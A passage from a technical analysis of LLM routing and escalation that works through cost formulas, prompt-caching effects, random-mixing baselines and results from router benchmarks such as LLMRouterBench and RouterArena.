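The published results put limits on how many tasks the random agent would have solved with another $2.10. Going from Qwen3-80B alone to random escalation solved 35 more tasks for $4.93, or about seven per dollar. At that rate, the extra $2.10 would have brought the random agent to 323 tasks, as many as the guided agent solved. That is the upper limit, since extra calls presumably help less and less. For the lower limit, an operator could spend the $2.10 on giving about 7% of the tasks, chosen at random, entirely to GPT-5.2, which would still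 bring the expected total to about 308.

At equal cost, the perplexity signal adds between 0 and 15 solved tasks out of 400. The true figure is probably in between, because GPT-5.2 alone solved only 313 tasks and the gains from random escalation must level off at some point. An operator with a hard limit on large-model calls, such as a rate limit, has good reason to prefer the guided agent. The experiment doesn't settle the choice for an operator who only cares about cost.

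Two later studies suggest better ways to design the comparison. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which also routes individual agent steps, tunes each baseline to make the same number of large-model calls and repeats random escalation with several random seeds. A secondary analysis matches large-model tokens instead, which would have exposed the problem here, since the guided agent fed GPT-5.2 about a million more input tokens than the random one. *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026) matches cost directly. It estimates how many of 144 questions random escalation would get right at the same cost as a trained router, by interpolating between the small model alone and a cascade that escalates every question the small model fails to answer.

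### The maze results

In MiniGrid the guided agent fell short of GPT-5.2. The figures below are again for Qwen3-80B and GPT-5.2, over 200 tasks.

| System | Success rate | Large-model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B only | 85.5% | 0 |
| Random escalation | 93.0% | 892 |
| Perplexity-guided escalation | 95.0% | 697 |
| GPT-5.2 only | 99.0% | 3,820 |

The guided agent's success rate of 95%, against 99% for the large model, means ten failures against two. It made up 19 of the 27 tasks by which the small model trailed the large one. With Qwen3-235B as the large model, the guided agent matched the large model's success rate, scoring 94.0% against 92.5% with 803 calls instead of 5,047, partly because Qwen3-235B was easier to match. ReDAct's general claim that it can reach the large model's quality therefore depends on which large model it is paired with. It fell short of the strongest one on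 the benchmark where that model was nearly perfect.

The guided agent's 697 calls are 18% of GPT-5.2's 3,820, somewhat above the 15% in the caption of the MiniGrid plot. They equal about 14% of the guided agent's own steps. It took about 5,075 steps in all, with an average of 24.1 on its 190 successful tasks and 50 on each of its ten failures.

Llama4-Maverick did worse as the small model. Adding escalation doubled its success rate for a modest extra cost, but the combined agent was still behind the Pareto frontier on the dollar plot. The agent spread its large-model calls almost evenly over the steps, much like random calls. Piatrashyn and colleagues think the model was too weak at the task to detect when it was doing badly.

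MiniGrid costs appear only in a plot, without token counts, so the price per call can't be calculated as it can for ALFWorld. The call counts still allow a rough check for the Qwen3-80B and GPT-5.2 pair. Random escalation made 28% more calls than guided escalation, so GPT-5.2 spending was lower with guided escalation unless each guided call cost at least 28% more. In ALFWorld, each guided call cost 18% to 35% more, depending on the models. The difference in MiniGrid is probably at the low end of that range or below it, because many of the calls came early, when the agent had started from a bad position and its history was still short. Guided escalation therefore probably beat random escalation on both calls and cost in MiniGrid.

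## What a large-model call costs

To calculate inference cost from the number of large-model calls, an operator also has to account for the small model's work on every request, the router, the actual length of each large-model call, any retries, and provider discounts on repeated text.

### The simplest cost formula

Pishehvar and colleagues begin with a cost model for cascades that depends on the escalation rate r:

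cost per request = 1 + ρr

Every request goes through the small model, which costs one unit, and a large-model call costs ρ units. If ρ is 12 and the system escalates a quarter of its requests, the average request costs 1 + 12 × 0.25 = 4 units, compared with 12 for calling the large model directly.

The formula is accurate if the small model answers once, all large-model calls are the same size and nothing else costs money. A fuller version is

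cost per request = g + ks + rL + v

Here g is the cost of running the router or checking the small model's answer, s is the price of one small-model answer, and k is the number of answers the system draws from the small model. L is the average price of the large-model calls the system makes, and v is the average cost of retries. If the router chooses before any model answers, the small model runs only on the requests sent to it, so ks becomes (1 − r)s.

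L has to be averaged over the escalated requests, which may be longer than the rest. ReDAct's guided calls, for instance, cost 18% to 35% more than randomly chosen ones.

### Paying for several small-model answers

Semantic entropy needs several sampled answers to each question, ten in the main experiments by Pishehvar and colleagues. The single unit in the simple formula then stands for ten small-model answers. To show the difference, let γ be the price of one large-model answer divided by the price of one small-model answer. Routing costs k + rγ, and sending everything to the large model costs γ. Routing is cheaper only if

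k + rγ < γ, which rearranges to γ > k ÷ (1 − r)

The system pays for k small-model samples on every request and avoids a large-model call only on the share 1 − r that it doesn't escalate. With ten samples, it saves money only if the large model costs more than 11 times as much as the small one when it escalates 10% of requests, more than 14 times at 30%, and almost 23 times at 56%.

The study's router did best on the GSM8K problems when it called the large model on 56% of them. The study uses parameter counts in place of prices, so γ is about 12 for its 1B and 12B models. Routing therefore cost 10 + 0.56 × 12 = 16.7 units per problem, 39% more than the 12 units it cost to call the large model every time.

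The simple formula gives the opposite result. If one unit is ten samples, ρ is only 1.2 and routing costs 1.67. The formula's always-large baseline is 1 + ρ, or 2.2, because it includes a small-model pass that is unnecessary when every query goes to the large model. Routing therefore appears to save 24%. Without that pass, the baseline is 1.2 and routing costs 39% more, as before.

Pishehvar and colleagues then repeated the experiment with fewer samples. The table shows the best settings they report for each sample count on the same 250 problems. "Combined" means semantic entropy together with a score based on token probabilities.

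| Samples | Signal | Escalation rate | Success rate | Cost (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Combined | 70% | 50.0% | 11.4 |
| 5 | Combined | 40% | 50.8% | 9.8 |
| 5 | Combined | 50% | 52.0% | 11.0 |
| 5 | Semantic entropy | 55% | 52.0% | 11.6 |
| 10 | Semantic entropy | 55% | 51.2% | 16.6 |
| 10 | Combined | 60% | 51.6% | 17.2 |
| None (large model only) | None | 100% | 48.4% | 12.0 |

Five samples detected the small model's errors about as well as ten, so the extra five doubled the sampling cost with almost no improvement in the signal. They did improve the answers slightly, because the system keeps the most common answer among the samples. The small model's own success rate rose from 31.2% with three samples to 36.4% with five and 39.2% with ten.

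At five samples the saving is between 3% and 18%, which is small enough for omitted costs to matter. The formula leaves out the cost of grouping the answers by meaning. A separate model of about 400 million parameters does this, using 20 comparisons for five answers and 90 for ten, although the texts it compares are short. The formula may also overstate the cost of sampling, because a server can read a long prompt once and then write several answers to it, which makes five samples cheaper than five separate calls.

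The conclusion also depends on the model pair. At the list prices quoted earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as Claude Haiku 5.5. If both write answers of the same length, drawing ten samples saves money as long as the system escalates fewer than 87.5% of requests. Gemini 4 Argon costs only eight times as much per output token as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When output makes up most of the bill, ten samples can never save money with that pair, and five do so only if the escalation rate stays below 37.5%. A signal based on the token probabilities of a single answer, as in ReDAct, has k = 1, so at a 56% escalation rate it saves money once the price ratio exceeds about 2.3.

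Another way to avoid sampling is to look up past results. Pishehvar and colleagues ran both models on 150 questions in advance and stored the outcomes. For a new question, the system finds the most similar stored questions and escalates if the small model tended to fail on them where the large one succeeded. The running cost fell to 6.8 units per request. But building the store took 150 × (10 + 12) = 3,300 units, so the system needs about 635 requests to break even with always calling the large model. The lookup also gave a far weaker signal than live sampling.

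### The router and the retries

A trained router that reads only the request usually costs almost nothing to run. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes one for agents that call external tools, such as a function that looks up a share price. At each step, a classifier with 67 million parameters picks one of eight language models. It makes at least 62 decisions a second on a cloud GPU that rents for about $0.35 an hour, so routing costs at most $1.57 per million queries. The language models it chose cost $2,750 per million queries.

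Building the router cost more than running it. Agarwal and colleagues ran all eight models on 99,125 queries to find out which models answered each query correctly, which cost about $2,300. The router saves $3,875 per million queries compared with GPT-5.3-chat, the most accurate single model, so it recovers the labeling cost after about 600,000 queries. The operator has to retrain it whenever the pool of models changes, which could be often given the pace of recent releases.

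The router becomes a real expense when it is itself a language model. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for Front-Door Routing*, Johnson and Lee (2026) tested general-purpose models as classifiers that sort each request into one of six task types, after which a fixed table picks the model to answer it. They list their best small classifier, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5-3B, at $0 per request because it runs on a rented GPU, though they note that the GPU costs about $0.75 an hour. The classifier took about a second per request, so handling one request at a time would cost about $206 per million requests. They paid less, roughly $85 per million, to use the much larger DeepSeek-V3 through its commercial API. Processing many requests at once would lower the classifier's cost, but they didn't measure by how much. A service with only 1,000 requests a day would pay $18 a day for the GPU, or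 1.8 cents per request, which is half the price worked out earlier for a 1,500-word summary by Claude Fable 5.2.

Johnson and Lee also include retries in their definition of savings. If the classifier sends a hard request to a cheap model and the answer is inadequate, the operator may have to pay for the expensive model as well. They define break-even accuracy as the classifier accuracy at which savings are zero, but they don't calculate it. They chose their 85% accuracy target separately, and the best small classifier reached 78% to 79%.

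The break-even accuracy is easy to derive for a simplified service. Suppose a share q of requests are easy enough for the small model, the classifier is right with probability a on easy and hard requests alike, and the operator notices every failure and retries it on the large model. Each easy request that goes to the small model saves L − s. Each hard request that goes there wastes s. The saving per request is

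qa(L − s) − (1 − q)(1 − a)s − g

and it is zero when

a = [(1 − q)s + g] ÷ [q(L − s) + (1 − q)s]

The accuracy a classifier needs to break even depends on the share of easy requests and the relative cost of the two models. If the large model costs 1 unit, the small model 0.1 and the classifier 0.01, and half the requests are easy, the break-even accuracy is 12%. If only a fifth are easy, it is 35%. If a fifth are easy and the small model costs 0.5 units, it is 82%. A classifier that is right 78% of the time would save money in the first two cases and lose it in the third.

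The calculation assumes that the operator notices every failure, so it may look better than it would in practice. An unnoticed failure adds nothing to the bill, so a service with poor checks can look cheaper than one with good checks. Johnson and Lee didn't run the models behind their classifier, so their experiment didn't measure retries or total cost.

*Switchcraft*'s results have a smaller gap of the same kind. The router declines 9% of queries because it predicts that no model will get them right, and the reported cost includes nothing for them. The agent then has to ask the user or try an expensive model. If the agent sent all of these queries to GPT-5.3-chat at that model's average price, the total would rise from $2,750 to about $3,350 per million queries, and the saving would drop from 59% to about 49%.

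### Calls of different lengths

A model with a lower list price can cost more per query. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, Qwen-3.5-9B and GPT-5-nano had the same input price, and Qwen's output price was less than half of GPT-5-nano's. Qwen still cost 23% more per query, because it splits the same text into about twice as many tokens and also wrote slightly more. GPT-5-nano generated an average of 272 output tokens per query, of which 206 were hidden reasoning.

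Costs vary even more between requests. Multi-turn queries were 1.5% of the test set but accounted for 69% of the router's spending. The test setup exaggerates this, because it made most models keep calling tools up to a limit of 21 calls, even after they had finished. Still, the router estimates a query's cost from each model's average, so it doesn't account for unusually expensive queries. Agarwal and colleagues tuned it to an average budget of $1,700 per million queries, but it spent $2,750.

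The length of a call also depends on the agent's design, even when the model is the same. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents*, Wang, Peng and Wang (2026) ran several agent designs with GPT-5.6 Luna on 300 software-repair tasks. The simplest was ReAct, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Another was their reproduction of TDP, which breaks the task into parts and plans them separately.

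| Agent design | Median calls per task | Median tokens per task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 15 | 128,000 | 60.3% |
| TDP | 86 | 1,075,000 | 22.3% |

TDP made 5.7 times as many calls as ReAct but used 8.4 times as many tokens, so its calls were roughly 47% longer on average. Multiplying TDP's number of calls by ReAct's average tokens per call would underestimate TDP's token use by about a third. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of cost, because they include input that the provider may have billed at a discount.

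### Prompt caching

When a language model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token. With prompt caching, the provider stores these results and reuses them if a later prompt begins with exactly the same text. If a word near the beginning changes, the model must reprocess everything after it. One model can't use results stored for another, and providers delete stored results after a time.

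Reusing stored results saves a lot of computation. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a small open model on a laptop GPU took 48 seconds to read a prompt of about 65,000 tokens. A repeat with the results stored took 0.21 seconds and cost 237 times less. Providers pass part of the saving on to customers. For the models in *Switchcraft*, OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price for cached text. In the three price lists studied by Lu, Lin and colleagues, the cached price is between 2% and 12.5% of the normal one.

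Agents benefit most, because they send their whole history again at every step. Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, calculated the effect for 600 published runs of coding agents, covering two agent programs and two open models. The typical run was long, with a median of 60 to 134 turns in the four groups. The cost of each turn is

cached tokens × cached price + new input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

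The published runs don't include bills, so Kumar and Pandey rebuilt the prompt at each turn and simulated the cache. On average, 98.6% of the input tokens came from the cache. Charging the full price for every input token overstated the total cost by a factor of 7.1.

If cached text costs a tenth of the list price and makes up 98.6% of input tokens, the average input token costs 0.986 × 0.1 + 0.014 × 1 = 0.113 of the list price. Charging every input token at the list price therefore overstates the input cost almost ninefold. Output gets no discount, so including it lowers the overall factor to about 7. The factor was 5.3 for runs of under 40 turns and 8 for runs of more than 130.

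These are upper-end figures, since the simulation assumes that the cache supplies nearly everything it could. A real cache can expire while an agent waits for a test to finish, and a provider may send the next request to a machine that doesn't have the stored results. If the cache works 90% as well as in the simulation, the factor falls to 4.0, and at 50% it falls to 1.45.

Kumar and Pandey found that three studies of routing for agents, AgentRouter, SWE-Router and MTRouter, left caching out of their costs. ReDAct also counts all input at full price. Leaving out caching tends to make routing look better than it is. A large model that handles every step can reuse its entire history from the cache, but when it takes over only occasionally, everything added since its last turn is billed at full price.

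### Handing one turn to a cheaper model

Suppose a large model has been working on a task, and a router hands the next turn to a small model that hasn't seen any of it. The large model would have read the history at its cached price. The small model has nothing cached, so it reads the history at its full input price. When the history is much longer than the new text and the output, the switch saves money only if

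small model's input price < large model's cached price

A small model with a lower input price doesn't always save money, because the large model may already have the text cached. If cached text costs a tenth of the list price, the small model's input price has to be less than a tenth of the large model's to save money on that text.

An example call has a prompt of 50,000 tokens, of which the last 1,000 are new, and an output of 500 tokens. The large model costs $4 per million input tokens, $0.40 per million cached input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. The small model costs a fifth as much, with input at $0.80 and output at $4.

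| Part of the turn | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| History (49,000 tokens) | $0.0196 | $0.0392 |
| New text (1,000 tokens) | $0.0040 | $0.0008 |
| Output (500 tokens) | $0.0100 | $0.0020 |
| Total | $0.0336 | $0.0420 |

Without caching, the large model's turn would cost $0.21, and the small model would appear to save 80%. With caching, the small model costs 25% more than the large one. The switch also adds about half a cent to the next turn if the large model takes over again, because it has to read the 1,000 new tokens and the small model's 500 tokens at full price. This brings the total loss to about 41%.

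Kumar and Pandey's rule leaves out output tokens, which are still much cheaper on the small model. In this example the switch would break even if the turn needed about 1,600 output tokens instead of 500. The rule also covers only a single turn. If the small model handles several turns in a row, it builds up its own cache, and the high cost of its first reading is spread over those turns. If cached input costs a tenth of the normal input price for both models, a small model at a fifth of the large model's price costs less for input after three consecutive turns.

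The large model's cost advantage in reading the history also depends on how much of it is cached. If only 75% is cached, the large model's average price for reading it is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.325 of its list price, so a model at a fifth of that list price is cheaper again. The best time to change models is therefore after a long pause, when the cache has expired.

Whether real pairs of models pass the test depends on the cached price. If cached text costs a tenth of the list price, Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 easily passes against Claude Fable 5.2's cached price of $0.80, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at $0.30 narrowly passes against Gemini 4 Argon's $0.40. The steepest discount in the study by Lu, Lin and colleagues cuts the price of cached text to 2% of the list price, so a small model would have to be over 50 times cheaper than the large one to pass.

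They also measured the penalty directly by moving conversations from DeepSeek's flash model, which had cached the history, to Qwen3.8-flash, which had not. Qwen was 44% to 47% cheaper when neither model had cached the history. But moving to Qwen cost 13 times as much as staying with the cached DeepSeek model for a history of 10,000 tokens, and 25 times as much for 100,000. Part of the difference came from Qwen splitting the same text into about 1.4 times as many tokens.

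In Kumar and Pandey's simulations, the small model cost 5% of the large model's list price, and cached text cost 10%. Giving the small model every turn that followed a tool output of more than 200 tokens saved 14.7%, but raising the cutoff to 5,000 tokens reduced the saving to 0.4%. Using a small model priced at 20% of the large model's list price increased the total cost.

The small model can also help without reading the history at all. In this arrangement it gets only the latest tool output and writes a short summary, which the large model then uses in place of the original. The large model keeps its cache, and every later prompt is shorter. If the summary is very short, this pays when

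turns remaining > small model's input price ÷ large model's cached price

With the prices in the example, the ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.40 = 2, so a summary saves money if more than two turns remain. A small model can therefore save money by summarizing even if using it for a whole turn would lose money. The savings were modest because most tool outputs in the 600 runs were short, with a median of 118 to 286 tokens. Summarizing nearly all of them saved 11% to 19%, but truncating them saved just as much without a model call. The simulations measure only cost, so they can't show which method would leave the agent better informed.

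The number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost between runs, compared with 4% for the average size of the tool outputs. A run with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much, since on each extra turn the model rereads everything before it. Some of this relationship is automatic, because a run's cost is the sum of its turns' costs. If the relationship holds when a router adds turns, a small model whose mistakes added 14% more turns would cancel the 14.7% saving from handing it whole turns.

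### Routing every turn with caching switched on

These calculations might suggest that a router should avoid switching models mid-conversation. Agarwal and colleagues tested this by replaying multi-turn conversations under three policies, with a separate simulated cache for each model. The first policy chooses a model at every turn, the second keeps the current model as long as the router predicts it will answer correctly, and the third chooses once, at the first turn.

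| Policy | Success rate | Cost per turn without caching | Cost per turn with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at every turn | 73.6% | 1.15¢ | 0.41¢ |
| Keep the current model if it seems able | 74.0% | 1.30¢ | 0.44¢ |
| Choose at the first turn only | 67.9% | 1.04¢ | 0.33¢ |

Caching cut the cost of choosing a model at every turn by 65%. Compared with choosing at every turn, keeping the current model cost 7% more for about the same success rate, and choosing only once cost 19% less but lowered the success rate by 5.7 percentage points.

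Switching worked here because some of the models were very cheap. GPT-5.4, the most expensive, costs $0.25 per million tokens for cached input, while GPT-5-nano costs $0.05 for uncached input. Moving from the first to the second passes Kumar and Pandey's test by a factor of five. A policy of staying with GPT-5.4 because it can still do the job means continuing to pay the higher price.

The replay probably understates the value of a cache in long sessions. Agarwal and colleagues had split conversations turn by turn among training, validation and test data, so they could replay only runs of consecutive turns that were all in the test set. A coding agent on its hundredth turn has much more history to reprocess. Agarwal and colleagues plan to have the router estimate what each model has in its cache and switch models only when that would lower the total cost.

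## Drawing the trade-off curve and comparing routers

Once every request has a price, an operator can plot a router's success rate against its inference cost. Each threshold gives one point, and moving the threshold across the whole range of scores gives a curve that shows the router's success rate at each budget.

### From thresholds to a curve

To draw the curve, researchers run both models once on every test request and record whether each answer was right and what it cost. The router scores every request. For any threshold on that score, the researchers can look up which recorded answer the system would have used and add up the correct answers and the costs without calling the models again. This doesn't work for agents, because each escalation changes the steps that follow, so every point on an agent's curve needs a new run.

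In an invented test of 100 requests, the small model gets 60 right and costs 1 cent per request, or $1 in total. The large model gets 90 right and costs 10 cents per request, or $10 in total. Router C costs nothing to run and ranks the requests from most to least doubtful. Among the 20 most doubtful, the small model gets 4 right and the large model gets 16, so escalating them adds 12 correct answers. The next four groups of 20 add 9, 5, 2 and 2. The last column shows what a system would get on average if it escalated the same number of requests at random.

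| Requests escalated | Inference cost | Success rate, Router C | Success rate, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 60% | 60% |
| 20 | $2.80 | 72% | 66% |
| 40 | $4.60 | 81% | 72% |
| 60 | $6.40 | 86% | 78% |
| 80 | $8.20 | 88% | 84% |
| 100 | $10.00 | 90% | 90% |

Every router's curve for this pair starts at the small model's point and ends at the large model's, so routers differ only in how far their curves rise above the random column between those points.

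A router that chooses among many models has no single threshold to move, so the curve for Avengers-Pro comes from varying how much weight the router gives to accuracy. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 12 routing systems, instead removed models too expensive for a given budget, let each router choose from the rest, and raised the budget step by step. Commercial routers usually appear on such plots as a single point.

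### What a coin flip can reach

Suppose a system ignores the content of each request and sends it to the large model with probability p. On average,

success rate = (1 − p) × 60% + p × 90%

inference cost = (1 − p) × $1 + p × $10

If a router sends tasks to the large model at random with probability p, success rate and cost both rise linearly with p. The system moves along a straight line from the small model's point to the large model's as p goes from 0 to 1. At p = 0.5, its success rate is 75% and its cost is $5.50.

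A router that scores 72% for $5.50 lies on the Pareto frontier of the small model, the large model and itself, because the small model succeeds less often and the large model costs more. But the coin flip solves three more requests for the same $5.50, and random choice with p = 0.4 also scores 72% for only $4.60. Router C does so for $2.80.

When only the two models and one router are on the plot, any router that costs between $1 and $10 and scores between 60% and 90% is on the Pareto frontier, even one that scores 61% for $9.99. The line for random routing cuts this rectangle from corner to corner, so half of the rectangle is worse than choosing at random. Being on the frontier is therefore weak evidence that a router is good when the plot contains few systems.

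An operator can mix any two systems in this way, including two routers or two settings of one router. The upper convex hull is the upper edge of the shape formed by joining every pair of points with a straight line. An operator can reach any point on the hull of the single models without any skill at routing, so a router should get credit only for results above that hull. The hull should also be drawn for a router's own curve, because wherever the curve sags between two settings, the operator can do better by mixing those settings.

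The hull describes averages, so the bill for a particular day can be higher or lower, and two identical requests may go to different models. On a plot with a logarithmic cost axis, the random line becomes a curve below the straight line between the two points. For an agent, the random line comes from assigning whole tasks to models at random. Choosing a model at random for each step can do much better, as ReDAct's random agent did in ALFWorld.

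The two tests produce different results on real models. In Li and colleagues' LLMRouterBench, five of the 13 single models are on the Pareto frontier, but only three are on the upper convex hull. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 57.9% for $59.60, is on the frontier because no other single model was both as good and as cheap. It is below the hull because a random mix of Qwen3-235B and GPT-5 would have scored 60.3% for the same cost.

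### Reducing a curve to one number

Hu and colleagues' RouterBench, a 2024 collection of about 405,000 recorded model answers, came with a measure called average improvement in quality. It is

area under the router's upper convex hull ÷ (highest cost − lowest cost)

which is the router's average success rate over all budgets in the range. Router C scores 80.4%, and random choice scores 75%.

Ong and colleagues used two other measures for RouteLLM. The first is the share of the performance gap that the router recovers:

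gap recovered = (router's success rate − small model's) ÷ (large model's success rate − small model's)

At 40 escalations, Router C recovers (81 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60) = 70% of the gap. The first measure averages this share over the full range of large-model calls. The second measure, used in the RouteLLM results given earlier, is the share of large-model calls needed to recover half or 80% of the gap.

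The same routers can rank differently depending on which of these numbers is used. Router D uses the same two models and scores 70% at 20 escalations, 80% at 40, 89% at 60, and 90% at both 80 and 100.

| Measure | Router C | Router D | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate over all budgets | 80.4% | 80.8% | 75% |
| Large-model calls to recover half the gap | 27 | 30 | 50 |
| Large-model calls to recover 80% of the gap | 52 | 49 | 80 |

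The two curves cross at about 45 escalations, or $5. Router C is better below that budget and Router D above it. Router D has the better average, but an operator with $2.80 to spend would get two fewer correct answers with it than with Router C. The average also weights all budgets equally, including those no operator would pick, while each call target describes only one point on the curve.

The share of the gap recovered doesn't reflect the size of the gap. In this example, a router that recovers 80% is 6 percentage points short of the large model, but it would be only 0.6 points short if the two models differed by 3 points. The measure becomes unstable as the gap approaches zero.

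All of these numbers can stay the same when prices change. If the large model's price dropped from 10 cents to 2 cents per request, the cost axis would shrink evenly and Router C's average would still be 80.4%. But at 60 escalations, the router would save only $0.40 compared with using the large model for every request, down from $3.60, so there would be little reason left to use it.

### LLMRouterBench

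Li and colleagues tested routers for cost on 12,446 prompts from ten datasets, covering math, code, knowledge questions, instruction following and tool use. They recorded answers from 13 strong models from eight providers. They trained the routers on 70% of the prompts, tested them on the other 30%, and repeated this with five random splits. GPT-5 was the most accurate single model, so it served as the main baseline.

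Their results let us compare each router with a random mix of Qwen3-235B and GPT-5, the pair that the two-model routers used. The last column below gives that mix's accuracy at the same cost as the router. The two Avengers-Pro rows show two of its 101 settings.

| System | Average accuracy | Total cost | Random mix at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B only | 55.7% | $6.93 | |
| Avengers-Pro, weight on accuracy 0.35 | 60.4% | $14.44 | 56.4% |
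| HybridLLM | 57.6% | $18.65 | 56.7% |
| FrugalGPT | 59.7% | $59.15 | 60.2% |
| Avengers-Pro, weight on accuracy 0.65 | 66.2% | $87.34 | 62.7% |
| RouteLLM | 67.7% | $111.26 | 64.7% |
| GPT-5 only | 66.0% | $125.60 | |

FrugalGPT did slightly worse than random mixing, and HybridLLM did slightly better. RouteLLM was more accurate than GPT-5 and cost 11% less. Avengers-Pro was well above the random-mixing line, and at its lower setting it outscored FrugalGPT at a quarter of the cost.

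Some of the routers' gains look like a scoring error. GraphRouter's cheapest setting cost $6.94, against $6.93 for Qwen3-235B alone, and the two scored within about a point of each other on nine of the ten datasets, so GraphRouter must have sent nearly everything to that model. But on the tenth, a set of open-ended requests called ArenaHard, GraphRouter scored 85.1% and Qwen3-235B scored 74.2%. RouteLLM spent about as much on ArenaHard as GPT-5 and scored 11 points higher, and FrugalGPT shows a similar jump for almost no extra money. The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues graded ArenaHard differently for these three routers. Correcting for this would take about a point off each router's average. FrugalGPT would then be about 1.5 points below the random mix, and RouteLLM's lead over GPT-5 would shrink from 1.7 points to about 0.6.

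The two axes also weight the prompts differently. Average accuracy counts every dataset equally, so the 60 math competition problems in AIME matter as much as 4,326 short factual questions. Total cost adds up the cost of every prompt, and one very hard exam, Humanity's Last Exam, accounts for about a third of GPT-5's total. No real service receives a mix of requests that matches both weightings.

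Li and colleagues report each router's accuracy gain over GPT-5 at its most accurate setting, which was up to 4%. They also report its cost saving at the cheapest setting that still matches GPT-5's accuracy, which is where the 31.7% figure mentioned earlier comes from. Both settings are picked using the test results, whereas an operator has to choose one in advance. This gives an advantage to routers tested at more settings. Avengers-Pro was tested at 101 and GraphRouter at three, while RouteLLM and FrugalGPT were tested only at their default thresholds.

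The commercial router in the benchmark, from OpenRouter, did far worse than any of these. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models, and its router chooses among them automatically. The router ran on nine of the datasets, without the tool-use tasks.

| System (nine datasets) | Average accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B only | 57.6% | $3.08 |
| Random choice among the 13 models | 55.0% | $43.45 |
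| OpenRouter's automatic router | 49.7% | $82.31 |
| GPT-5 only | 65.6% | $106.61 |

OpenRouter cost 27 times as much as Qwen3-235B and was 8 points less accurate. It also did worse than picking a model at random for each request, and cost almost twice as much. Its model pool differed from the benchmark's, but it was larger and included GPT-5, so a lack of good models can't explain the result. OpenRouter may be tuned for ordinary requests, which are much easier than those in these datasets.

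Noncommercial routers also had weak results. In a second experiment, which ignored cost, Li and colleagues had routers choose among 20 models of about 7 billion parameters each. Four of the five routers scored between 70.3% and 71.9%, compared with 68.0% for the best single model, Qwen3-8B. The fifth, RouterDC, scored 61.3%. Always using the best model for each dataset would have scored 73.1%, so the routers may have learned little more than to tell math from code.

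Price changes can alter these comparisons even when the router stays the same. If DeepSeek-R1 had cost a quarter as much, its total would have been $14.90 and it would have dominated HybridLLM, which scored 57.6% for $18.65. HybridLLM would have gone from slightly better than a random mix to worse than a single model.

### RouterArena

Lu, Liu and colleagues designed RouterArena to compare complete routing products, including commercial ones, so each router keeps its own pool of models. The test has 8,400 questions from 23 datasets, covering nine subject areas based on the Dewey library classification. They ran 42 models on every question and labeled a question hard if at most four models got it right.

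They combine accuracy A and the cost per 1,000 questions into one score. First they put cost on a scale from 0 to 1, where cheaper is higher:

C = (log₂ 200 − log₂ cost) ÷ (log₂ 200 − log₂ 0.0044)

The two constants are the costs in dollars of the most expensive and cheapest models. The score is then

score = (1 + β) × A × C ÷ (β × A + C)

where β is the weight on cost. The default is 0.1. In October 2025 GPT-5, which was on the list because OpenAI's product includes a router, had an accuracy of 74.0% at $14.02, for a score of 0.63. MIRT-BERT, an academic router, had 66.9% at $0.15, for a score of 0.67, and ranked first. With β at 0.01, GPT-5 ranked first of the 12 systems. With β at 1, it ranked last. The order depends on how much the reader cares about money, which the curve would leave open.

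Because C uses the logarithm of cost, each doubling of cost lowers C by the same amount. Going from $0.10 to $0.20 per 1,000 questions lowers C as much as going from $10 to $20. For a service with a million questions a month, the first change adds $100 to the monthly bill and the second adds $10,000.

A single score also doesn't show which kinds of questions a router gets wrong. MIRT-BERT was slightly more accurate than GPT-5 on easy questions (95.9% to 95.1%), but it got only 7.1% of the hard ones right, compared with 27.5% for GPT-5. Costs also depend heavily on the kind of request. On the main test, a simple router that looks up similar past questions cost $4.27 per 1,000 questions, less than a third of GPT-5's cost. On 100 questions about long documents, the same router cost $300.30 per 1,000, more than six times GPT-5's $45.70, and was slightly less accurate.

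A simpler check is to use the results of the 42 single models to compare each router's accuracy with that of the best model in its own pool. Eight of the academic routers can be checked this way, and none was clearly better. CARROT scored 67.2%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was in its pool, scored 67.7% alone. MIRT-BERT scored 66.9%, the same as DeepSeek's chat model, which was in its pool. A router that only matches its best model can still be worthwhile if it costs less. Lu, Liu and colleagues calculated that CARROT cost about 35% less than its best model and lost less than 2% in accuracy. NIRT-BERT, however, cost 378% as much as its best model for about the same accuracy.

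A router with a badly set threshold can still rank first on some measures, as RouteLLM did on three of RouterArena's six. RouteLLM chose between GPT-4o, which scored 66.4% alone, and Mixtral 8x7B, which scored 47.0%. It also scored 47.0%, so it must have sent almost everything to Mixtral. One of the measures it led was robustness, the share of questions for which the router makes the same choice after someone rewords the question. A router that always picks the same model gets a perfect robustness score. Another table in the same study lists RouteLLM at 62.2% and a much higher cost, presumably from a different threshold, so the two results are probably two points on one curve.

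The leaderboard has changed a lot since then. These are some entries from October 2025 and from RouterArena's table around the start of June 2026, with costs per 1,000 questions.

| System | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sqwish Router | not listed | 76.4% at $0.18 |
| Weave Router | not listed | 76.3% at $0.94 |
| Azure Model Router | 68.1% at $0.54 | 72.8% at $0.22 |
| vLLM Semantic Router | 67.3% at $1.67 | 66.5% at $0.06 |
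| GPT-5 | 74.0% at $14.02 | 74.0% at $10.02 |
| Not Diamond | 68.0% at $9.34 | 60.8% at $4.10 |

By June 2026 GPT-5 ranked tenth of 19 in RouterArena's table, and R2-Router, which had led an earlier version, ranked fifth. Sqwish was more accurate than GPT-5 at about a fiftieth of the cost. Some of that progress probably comes from newer models. The vLLM router's cost fell 28-fold with little change in accuracy, which suggests its developers switched to cheaper models. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the table has no newer single model as a baseline, so readers can't tell how much of the progress came from better routing and how much from better models. Li and colleagues criticize RouterArena because its routers choose from different pools of models, which makes them hard to compare.

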